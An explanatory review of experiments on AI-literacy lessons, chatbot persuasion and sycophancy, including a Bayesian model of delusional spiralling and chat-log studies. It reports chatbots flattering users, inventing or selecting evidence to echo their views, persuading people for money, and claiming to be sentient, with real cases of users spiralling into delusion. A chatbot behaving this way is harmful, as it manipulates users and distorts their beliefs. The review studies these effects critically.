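Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as one explanation for the mistakes. Learning how the assistant worked may have made it seem more competent, so people accepted its suggestions too readily. One participant who had the longer lesson said they could use the suggestions effectively or dismiss bad ones. People in that group also found the assistant easier to use, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Greater trust might also be expected to lead people to accept more suggestions, but acceptance rates did not clearly differ between groups.

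Alternatively, understanding the assistant may have made people focus on whether a suggestion suited the letter and pay less attention to its spelling. That should have improved the letters' content, but researchers who rated their relevance, flow and tone found no clear difference between the groups. Participants may also have decided that a quick draft mattered more than a polished one, since they had only 20 minutes, but it is not obvious why the longer lesson would make them more likely to make that choice.

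The planted mistakes were also a strange test of what people had learned, because language models rarely misspell words. An accurate account of how they work gives users little reason to look for spelling mistakes. The lesson might have been more useful if the assistant had invented qualifications for the applicant. Rismani and colleagues' experiment is a reason to test lessons before assuming they help, but it is weak evidence that understanding language models generally makes people careless.

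### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a lesson of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model during its training. In the pretraining stage, they choose the next word in a text, and a wrong choice raises their "loss", a score for error. They then learn to answer questions by imitating examples. In the last stage, they compare two acceptable answers and pick the one that earns the higher reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

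The researchers randomly assigned people to this lesson or an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and a third helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". Participants knew they would not lose real money. The table shows how many of the 274 participants agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel.

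| Chatbot's aim | After the history video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money without a cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Promoted hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues found that LLMimic reduced the odds of successful persuasion by 42% (p = .045), after adjusting for things like education and prior trust in AI. The overall success rate fell by 11 percentage points, or about a fifth, so the chatbots did not persuade 42% fewer people.

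The evidence for this effect is not very strong. A simple comparison of the overall percentages gives a p-value of about .06, and the total effect in the researchers' own mediation analysis had a p-value of .053. None of the three differences was significant by itself. All three point in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging, but the true effect could be close to zero.

The analysis excluded another 195 people who started the study, mostly because they didn't finish or failed attention checks. If more impatient people quit LLMimic than quit the video, those who remained in the LLMimic group might have been harder to persuade anyway. This is probably not a serious problem, because the final groups were similar in size, education, experience with AI and prior trust in it.

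Fan and colleagues also tested whether the lesson worked by raising AI literacy or lowering trust. Participants who used LLMimic rated their own AI literacy higher than the other group did, but trust fell by about the same amount in both groups. Neither self-rated literacy (p = .72) nor trust (p = .62) predicted whether the chatbot persuaded people. On the researchers' standardised scale, literacy accounted for an estimated −0.010 of the total effect of −0.138.

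So people may have become harder to persuade for reasons that these ratings didn't capture. The literacy questionnaire asked, for example, whether people could explain how AI learns from data. It also asked whether they could notice AI influencing them and whether they could prevent it, and the lesson made no clear difference to either answer. The lesson did raise people's ratings of their ability to choose tools for programming an AI, although in the exercises they only chose words and answers and did no programming. Self-ratings were evidently a poor measure of the lesson's effects.

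The effect may have occurred because the lesson also taught persuasion tactics. In the lesson's pretraining stage, participants saw examples of manipulative language. In the next stage, they produced persuasive messages about losing weight that appealed to logic and credibility. The last stage showed how language models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. The lesson therefore gave participants persuasion knowledge as well as a structural model. Orchinik and Rand substantially reduced persuasion with just a one-paragraph warning. The experiment can't show whether learning about training added anything.

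LLMimic also seems to have made people more likely to resist a legitimate request. The success rate fell by 6.7 percentage points for the charity and 6.2 points for the chatbot that wanted money without a cause. These figures are too imprecise to rule out a difference, but they don't suggest that people got better at resisting the malicious chatbot in particular. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMimic may build general resistance, which could make people ignore good advice from a chatbot.

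The researchers also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had used LLMimic offered more to the charity than the other group ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43 against $61). But only 11 people in each group agreed to pay the malicious chatbot, and the money was imaginary. The lesson may also have changed who agreed to pay, so the payers in the two groups could differ in other ways.

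The other sign was that people who had used LLMimic rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful (6.17 against 5.31 out of 7). However, this rating measured whether they felt they had enough information to make an informed decision, not whether the chatbot had been honest. According to the researchers' analysis of its messages, the chatbot often gave one-sided information and stressed that rooms were scarce. LLMimic users could therefore be mistaken in feeling better informed, even though fewer of them chose the hotels it promoted.

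### When an explanation helps or backfires

These lessons had different aims, and only some dealt with mistakes or persuasion. The lesson tested in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) is a useful comparison because it covered ChatGPT's limitations as well as how it works. High school seniors, some of whom had read the lesson, solved math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students followed 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the lesson did not reduce this rate. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the paper, the lesson did make students more likely to reject correct recommendations.

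| Lesson | What it taught | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, machine video | Next-word prediction | Agreed with the chatbot as often overall, but less often when it contradicted itself |
| Rismani and colleagues, longer video | How the assistant generates and filters suggestions | Left more mistakes in their letters |
| Fan and colleagues, LLMimic | Stages of training, invented facts, persuasion tactics | Agreed to fewer requests and recommendations |
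| Puppart and Aru, text | How ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it | Followed wrong advice as often, but rejected more correct advice |

The two videos that focused on how the software works left viewers to infer that it could mislead them. The machine video never mentioned that language models make mistakes, and a viewer could reasonably come away impressed that a program had learned from more text than a person could read in thousands of years. Viewers still have to realize that a likely next word can be part of a false sentence, and then remember this when they read an answer. A lesson can therefore improve people's scores on a test of how language models work without making them more careful.

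False confidence seems most likely when a lesson makes people feel capable but gives them no practice in finding errors. Chen and colleagues' machine video raised viewers' confidence in using language models, though it gave no advice on how to use them. That confidence wasn't necessarily false, since the researchers didn't test how well people could use a chatbot. Training about sycophancy could also create false confidence if people conclude that flattery no longer works on them.

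Explanations of individual answers carry a similar risk. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, they made people agree more with wrong answers as well as correct ones. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer may give users unjustified confidence. A general lesson on language models could help people see this problem, but only if it teaches that a chatbot's account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate.

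People who learn that a chatbot makes mistakes, but not how to recognise them, are more likely to become suspicious of everything it says. Suppose a student follows 80% of a chatbot's correct recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, and then general suspicion lowers both figures by 10 percentage points. If half the recommendations are wrong and each question has only two possible answers, the student will do no better overall. On puzzles with many possible answers, the student could do worse, because rejecting a wrong recommendation doesn't guarantee finding the right answer.

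Directly encouraging distrust can have the same problem. The research centre TRR 318 describes an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Telling people to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Classifying shapes is quite different from talking to a chatbot, but both require people to tell good advice from bad.

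Lessons seem more likely to encourage useful caution when they tell people where the risk is greatest. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* describes a randomised trial with about 600 people, some of whom saw a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. On a five-point scale, people who saw the animation rated their intention to ask riskier questions, such as what their symptoms meant, at 2.42, compared with 3.12 for people who saw neither. The lessons did not reduce people's intention to ask lower-risk questions.

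The lessons may have made people selectively cautious because people can recognise a question about their own symptoms before they ask it, without having to detect an error in a fluent answer. A lesson can also teach people what to do with an answer. Clerc and colleagues, for example, combined an explanation of language models with practice in questioning them. The health trial measured only intentions, though, and someone worried about a symptom may still ask ChatGPT what it means.

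## Why knowing about a chatbot's bias may not protect the user

Sycophancy is harder to spot than a risky health question, because an answer that flatters the user can look exactly like an honest answer that agrees with them. Someone may know that chatbots tend to side with their users and still conclude that they are right when a chatbot sides with them.

### How agreement feeds on itself

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their colleagues seem to be avoiding them. The chatbot agrees, and the user takes this as evidence. Their next message is more certain, which gives the chatbot a stronger claim to agree with. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) calls this loop bidirectional belief amplification and compares it to a psychiatric condition in which two people reinforce the same delusion. A friend might object at some point, but chatbots tend to back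 down too easily when users challenge them.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated the loop by having GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the chatbot in more than 300 short conversations about a worrying event at work. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This is some evidence that a chatbot's replies can come to reflect a user's fears, but a language model imitating a paranoid person can't show how a real paranoid person would react.

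### What an agreement is worth

The loop is stronger if the user treats each agreement as strong evidence. A toy calculation, which is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies, shows how much this depends on the user's mental model. Suppose a chatbot echoes the user's view half the time, and otherwise gives an independent answer that is right 80% of the time. Then

chance of agreement if the user is right = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

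chance of agreement if the user is wrong = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

An informed user, who knows all this, should multiply their odds of being right by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 after each agreement. A naive user, who thinks the chatbot never echoes anyone, would multiply them by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If both start at 50% confidence and the chatbot agrees five times in a row, the informed user reaches 88% and the naive user 99.9%.

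An informed user can reason correctly and still be misled by bad luck. The chatbot agrees five times in a row with 59% of users who are right and 8% of users who are wrong, so about 12% of the users who get five agreements in a row are wrong.

The amount of sycophancy the user expects also matters. Someone who thinks this chatbot echoes people only a fifth of the time would reach 98.6% after five agreements, much closer to the naive user's result than to the informed user's. Knowing vaguely that chatbots flatter people may therefore provide little protection.

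### A model of delusional spiralling

In the toy calculation, the user's growing confidence doesn't affect the chatbot's answers. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations in which it does. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user is unsure about a fact, H, such as whether vaccines are safe (H = 1) or dangerous (H = 0). Each round of conversation has four steps:

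1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. In the simulations vaccines are safe, and each piece has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, the bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if that means inventing it. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
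4. The user updates their belief:

new belief in H ∝ P(response | H, the user's mental model of the bot) × old belief in H

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A naive user's mental model has π = 0, so they treat every response as honest evidence. Each response then multiplies the odds by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5 in the direction it points. This matches the number in the toy calculation only by coincidence.

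Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user becomes at least 99% confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds. A naive user who starts at 50% reaches 99% after receiving 12 more misleading responses than accurate ones. Each extra misleading response multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, so 12 of them raise the odds from even to about 130 to 1, and 99% confidence requires 99 to 1.

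This becomes much more likely if the first few responses happen to be misleading. If π is 0.5 and the user's confidence in the falsehood is q, the chance that the next response is misleading is 0.5q + 0.5 × 0.4. For an undecided user that is 45%, so the next response is more likely to be accurate. Once the user has seen two more misleading responses than accurate ones, q rises to 69% and the chance that the next response is misleading rises to 55%. The user is now more likely to move further from the truth than back towards it. This happens even though the bot only supports whatever the user has just said and has no goal of promoting a particular belief.

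The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They also simulated an informed user, who knows how the bot chooses its responses but has to work out during the conversation how often it is sycophantic. Another version of the bot could only choose which true piece of evidence to report. The table compares the rate of catastrophic spirals with the very low rate for a bot that is never sycophantic.

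| User | Bot that can invent evidence | Bot that only selects true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Higher at every rate of sycophancy, reaching 50% when π is 1 | Higher from π = 0.1 upwards, but less so than when the bot can invent evidence |
| Informed | Much lower than for naive users, but still above the comparison rate from π = 0.1 to 0.5; declines from 0.6 | Lower than for naive users, but still above the comparison rate from π = 0.2 upwards |

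Informed users do better with a very sycophantic bot than with a moderately sycophantic one because constant agreement is easy to detect. Once they realise that the bot supports almost everything they say, they stop counting its support as evidence. This protects them from the delusion, but they also learn very little from the bot, so their confidence tends to stay close to 50%.

A sycophantic bot that selects from true evidence is harder to detect than one that invents it, and checking each claim wouldn't help because every claim is true. If a user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial bot reports supporting evidence 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports the claim, which happens 64% of the time. Chandra and colleagues found that informed users were more vulnerable to this bot than to the one that invented evidence,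 probably because selection leaves fewer statistical traces.

### What the result depends on

In the paper's simulations, a naive user reasons perfectly from a false belief about the bot, and correcting that belief prevents most of the spirals. The paper's title could therefore give the wrong impression that good reasoning hardly helps.

Probability theory also limits how often informed users, but not naive ones, can spiral. If someone's mental model of their evidence is right, they will be wrong about 1% of the time when they are 99% sure, so a person who starts undecided has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. This limit applies to an informed user's average risk across all the sycophancy rates they consider possible, so the risk with a particular bot can be somewhat higher.

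Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increases can be small but argue that they matter at scale, because 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair point about public health, but an individual who understood sycophancy as well as their informed user does would be fairly safe.

In some respects, real people will probably do worse than the model's informed user, who knows the exact rule by which the bot chooses its responses, remembers every round, and has no wish to be right. Each response in the model also reports newly drawn evidence, whereas a chatbot may repeat the same argument in five different ways, and a person could easily count it as five pieces of evidence.

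Real people should do better than the simulated user in other respects. The simulated user gets information only from the bot, while a person can ask a friend or read a newspaper. The simulated user also starts undecided, but few people are undecided about whether they live in a false universe. A naive user who initially gave the falsehood a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true would need 29 more misleading responses than accurate ones, instead of 12. The researchers describe their results as an upper limit on how well people can resist sycophancy, but this holds only for people who rely on the chatbot alone and start undecided.

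### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

An experiment with real people gives a more optimistic picture. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then some discussed the decision with a chatbot, and others decided without one.

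The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for participants' initial leanings than against them. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further apart. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less but did not reliably push them apart.

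Conlon and Schwardmann think people got useful information from the chatbot and allowed for its usual level of sycophancy, much as an informed Bayesian would. Extra sycophancy would still affect them because it was more than they were used to. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users (p = .02), which would make sense if experience teaches people to discount agreement. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't randomly vary what people knew about sycophancy.

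These findings are compatible with the simulations, in which informed users who talk to a moderately sycophantic bot also move towards the truth on average, while a small number spiral. An average over short conversations about economic decisions would not reveal rare spirals that take weeks. Still, the experiment suggests that a sycophantic chatbot can leave most people better informed than no chatbot.

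### Judging an agreeable chatbot as objective

Users have to see a chatbot as biased to discount its agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often describe sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest. A 2025 preprint of the same research reports that people were about as likely to use such words for a sycophantic chatbot as for a critical one.

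In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving version, and about half a point less willing to take steps such as apologising. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again.

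The comparison exaggerates the harm from ordinary sycophancy because the other chatbot criticised what people had done, and some of the difference may come from that criticism lowering people's opinion of their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also had no group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot.

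Another experiment tested whether scepticism about the source helps. The researchers gave 801 people a reply to an imaginary conflict and told them, at random, that it came from a person or from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but an approving reply affected their judgement of the conflict as much as it affected the other group's.

The adviser's approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. This fits the idea that a mistaken mental model makes sycophancy more powerful. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't randomly assign this perception, and people may call the adviser objective because they are pleased to be told they're right.

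The effects also remained after the researchers controlled for AI knowledge, which they measured by counting how many AI models each participant had heard of. But a person can have heard of many AI models without knowing that training on human ratings tends to make chatbots agreeable, so this result is little evidence about whether understanding how chatbots work protects users.

Other studies suggest that people see bias mainly when a chatbot disagrees with them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a chatbot with an objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Their ratings of respect, satisfaction and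 trust did not differ reliably between an ordinary chatbot and the sycophantic versions. Users who judge bias by how pleasant a conversation feels may therefore trust a sycophantic chatbot over an objective one.

The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study in which people became more sceptical when a chatbot changed its opinion to match theirs and also complimented them. Without the compliments, they noticed the change much less and often thought the chatbot seemed more authentic. Learning to distrust compliments would not help users detect this kind of sycophancy.

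### Training people to ask for criticism

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether training can break the loop. They asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to rank items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations. Participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and submitted a final one, twice before the training and twice after it.

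All 60 participants watched a short video about AI that explained sycophancy. The 28 people in the control group then learned general ways to write clearer prompts. The other 32 learned more about monitoring the chatbot's agreement and their own bias, and were taught five strategies, such as leaving their assumptions out of prompts and asking for critical evaluation.

The experiment shows why the loop is hard for users to break. Each extra wrong item among a participant's initial choices was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's advice. Participants whose advice repeated more of their errors also had worse final rankings. People who knew little about survival therefore tended to get worse advice than people who knew more, even though they needed better advice.

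Sycophancy may not explain all of these errors. Some wrong items probably sound useful enough that both people and language models would pick them, so GPT-4o might have recommended them even if it had not seen the participant's ranking. The researchers did not test this. They also suggest that a language model may repeat items simply because they appear in the conversation, which would produce the same errors even without sycophancy.

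After the training, the odds that GPT-4o would copy a wrong item into the same position in its own ranking fell by about three quarters compared with the control group (95% interval 27% to 91%). But it repeated wrong items somewhere in its ranking about as often as before, and participants' final rankings did not detectably improve in either group. Participants seem to have learned to make the chatbot's copying less obvious without getting rid of their errors.

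Even the improvement is uncertain. The trained group started with a higher score than the control group on a related measure, which was how closely the chatbot's ordering of shared wrong items matched the user's. Unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement, so some of the later drop may not be due to the training. With 60 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in final rankings. Both groups saw the video about sycophancy, so the experiment tests the value of the extra strategies and can't show the effect of awareness alone.

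### Spirals in people who suspected the chatbot

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe, although he had no history of mental illness. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery with a chatbot's help. According to Chandra and colleagues, transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

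Knowing about the bias may help less if the user learns of it late. A Bayesian who is warned before the first message can discount each agreement as it comes, but one who becomes suspicious after hundreds of messages has to reconsider all the earlier agreements. People are unlikely to do this well, especially if the chatbot helps them assess whether their suspicion is justified. A user who is attached to the chatbot might also be reluctant to see its support as empty.

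Some technical experience does not guarantee protection either. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes a woman who had worked on language models and hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect her dead brother. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the woman, who was 26, believed she could communicate with her brother through the chatbot when doctors admitted her to a psychiatric hospital.

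Her case can't show how much it helps to understand chatbots. Live Science reports that she had used language models for school and work, but it is unclear how much she knew about their training or whether she had heard of sycophancy. She also had a history of depression and anxiety and was taking prescription stimulants. Knowledge might reduce the risk considerably and still fail to protect someone who is grieving and ill.

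*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the largest collection of such conversations, 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had. The researchers used a language model to classify the messages and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages and signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots also misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

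That 80% is the share of messages in which Moore and colleagues found features such as praise or agreement. A message can contain praise and also give sound information, so the figure is different from the sycophancy rate in Chandra and colleagues' model. An informed user in that model should have quickly noticed a sycophancy rate of 80%. Even with this difference, the logs suggest that people can receive a great deal of flattery without discounting it.

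Moore and colleagues studied only people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so they can't say how common spirals are or whether sycophancy is more frequent in these conversations than in harmless ones. Known cases are also a poor basis for judging whether knowing about the bias protects users, because someone who recognised the flattery on the second day and closed the app would not appear in the records.

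### Recognising sycophancy in one's own conversation

A user can know that chatbots are often sycophantic without knowing whether a particular answer is. In the toy calculation, an undecided user who understands the chatbot perfectly knows that two thirds of its agreements are echoes (0.5 / 0.75), but can't tell which ones. Each time the chatbot agrees, the user can also believe that they really are right, because that could be true and is pleasant to believe.

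Ibrahim and colleagues offer several reasons why their warnings about flattery changed people's opinion of the chatbot but did not clearly change their judgement of the conflict. People tend to see bias in others but not in themselves, so they may accept a warning without applying it to their own conversation. The warnings also left people feeling just as understood and cared for, and this feeling may be what persuades them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which flattery influenced people even when they recognised it as insincere.

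The warnings about deliberate persuasion that Orchinik and Rand tested may have worked better partly because a chatbot that argues against your views is easier to notice than one that shares them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have used "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with false statements, endorsing what people did in a conflict, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they describe a situation. Someone who has learned to expect a chatbot to agree with false statements may not notice that it has only their side of an argument.

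Users can look for sycophancy more directly by comparing answers. In *AI Sycophancy*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that some users compare different chatbots or test one for inconsistency. For example, a user could ask about a conflict, then start a new conversation and describe it as if they were the other person. If the chatbot sides with the writer both times, its support is little evidence that the user is right.

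Asking in a second conversation can be worth the trouble because a chatbot that only echoes the user would never disagree, so a disagreement is strong evidence. In the toy calculation, if the chatbot agrees with a view in one conversation and rejects the opposite view in another, the odds that the view is right rise by a factor of 1.5 × 4 = 6. An undecided user would reach 86%, almost as high as after five agreements. But this assumes the chatbot's answers are unrelated when it isn't echoing the user, and a chatbot that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in both conversations. The user also has to leave their own opinion out of the second conversation, which is hardest for someone who is already convinced.
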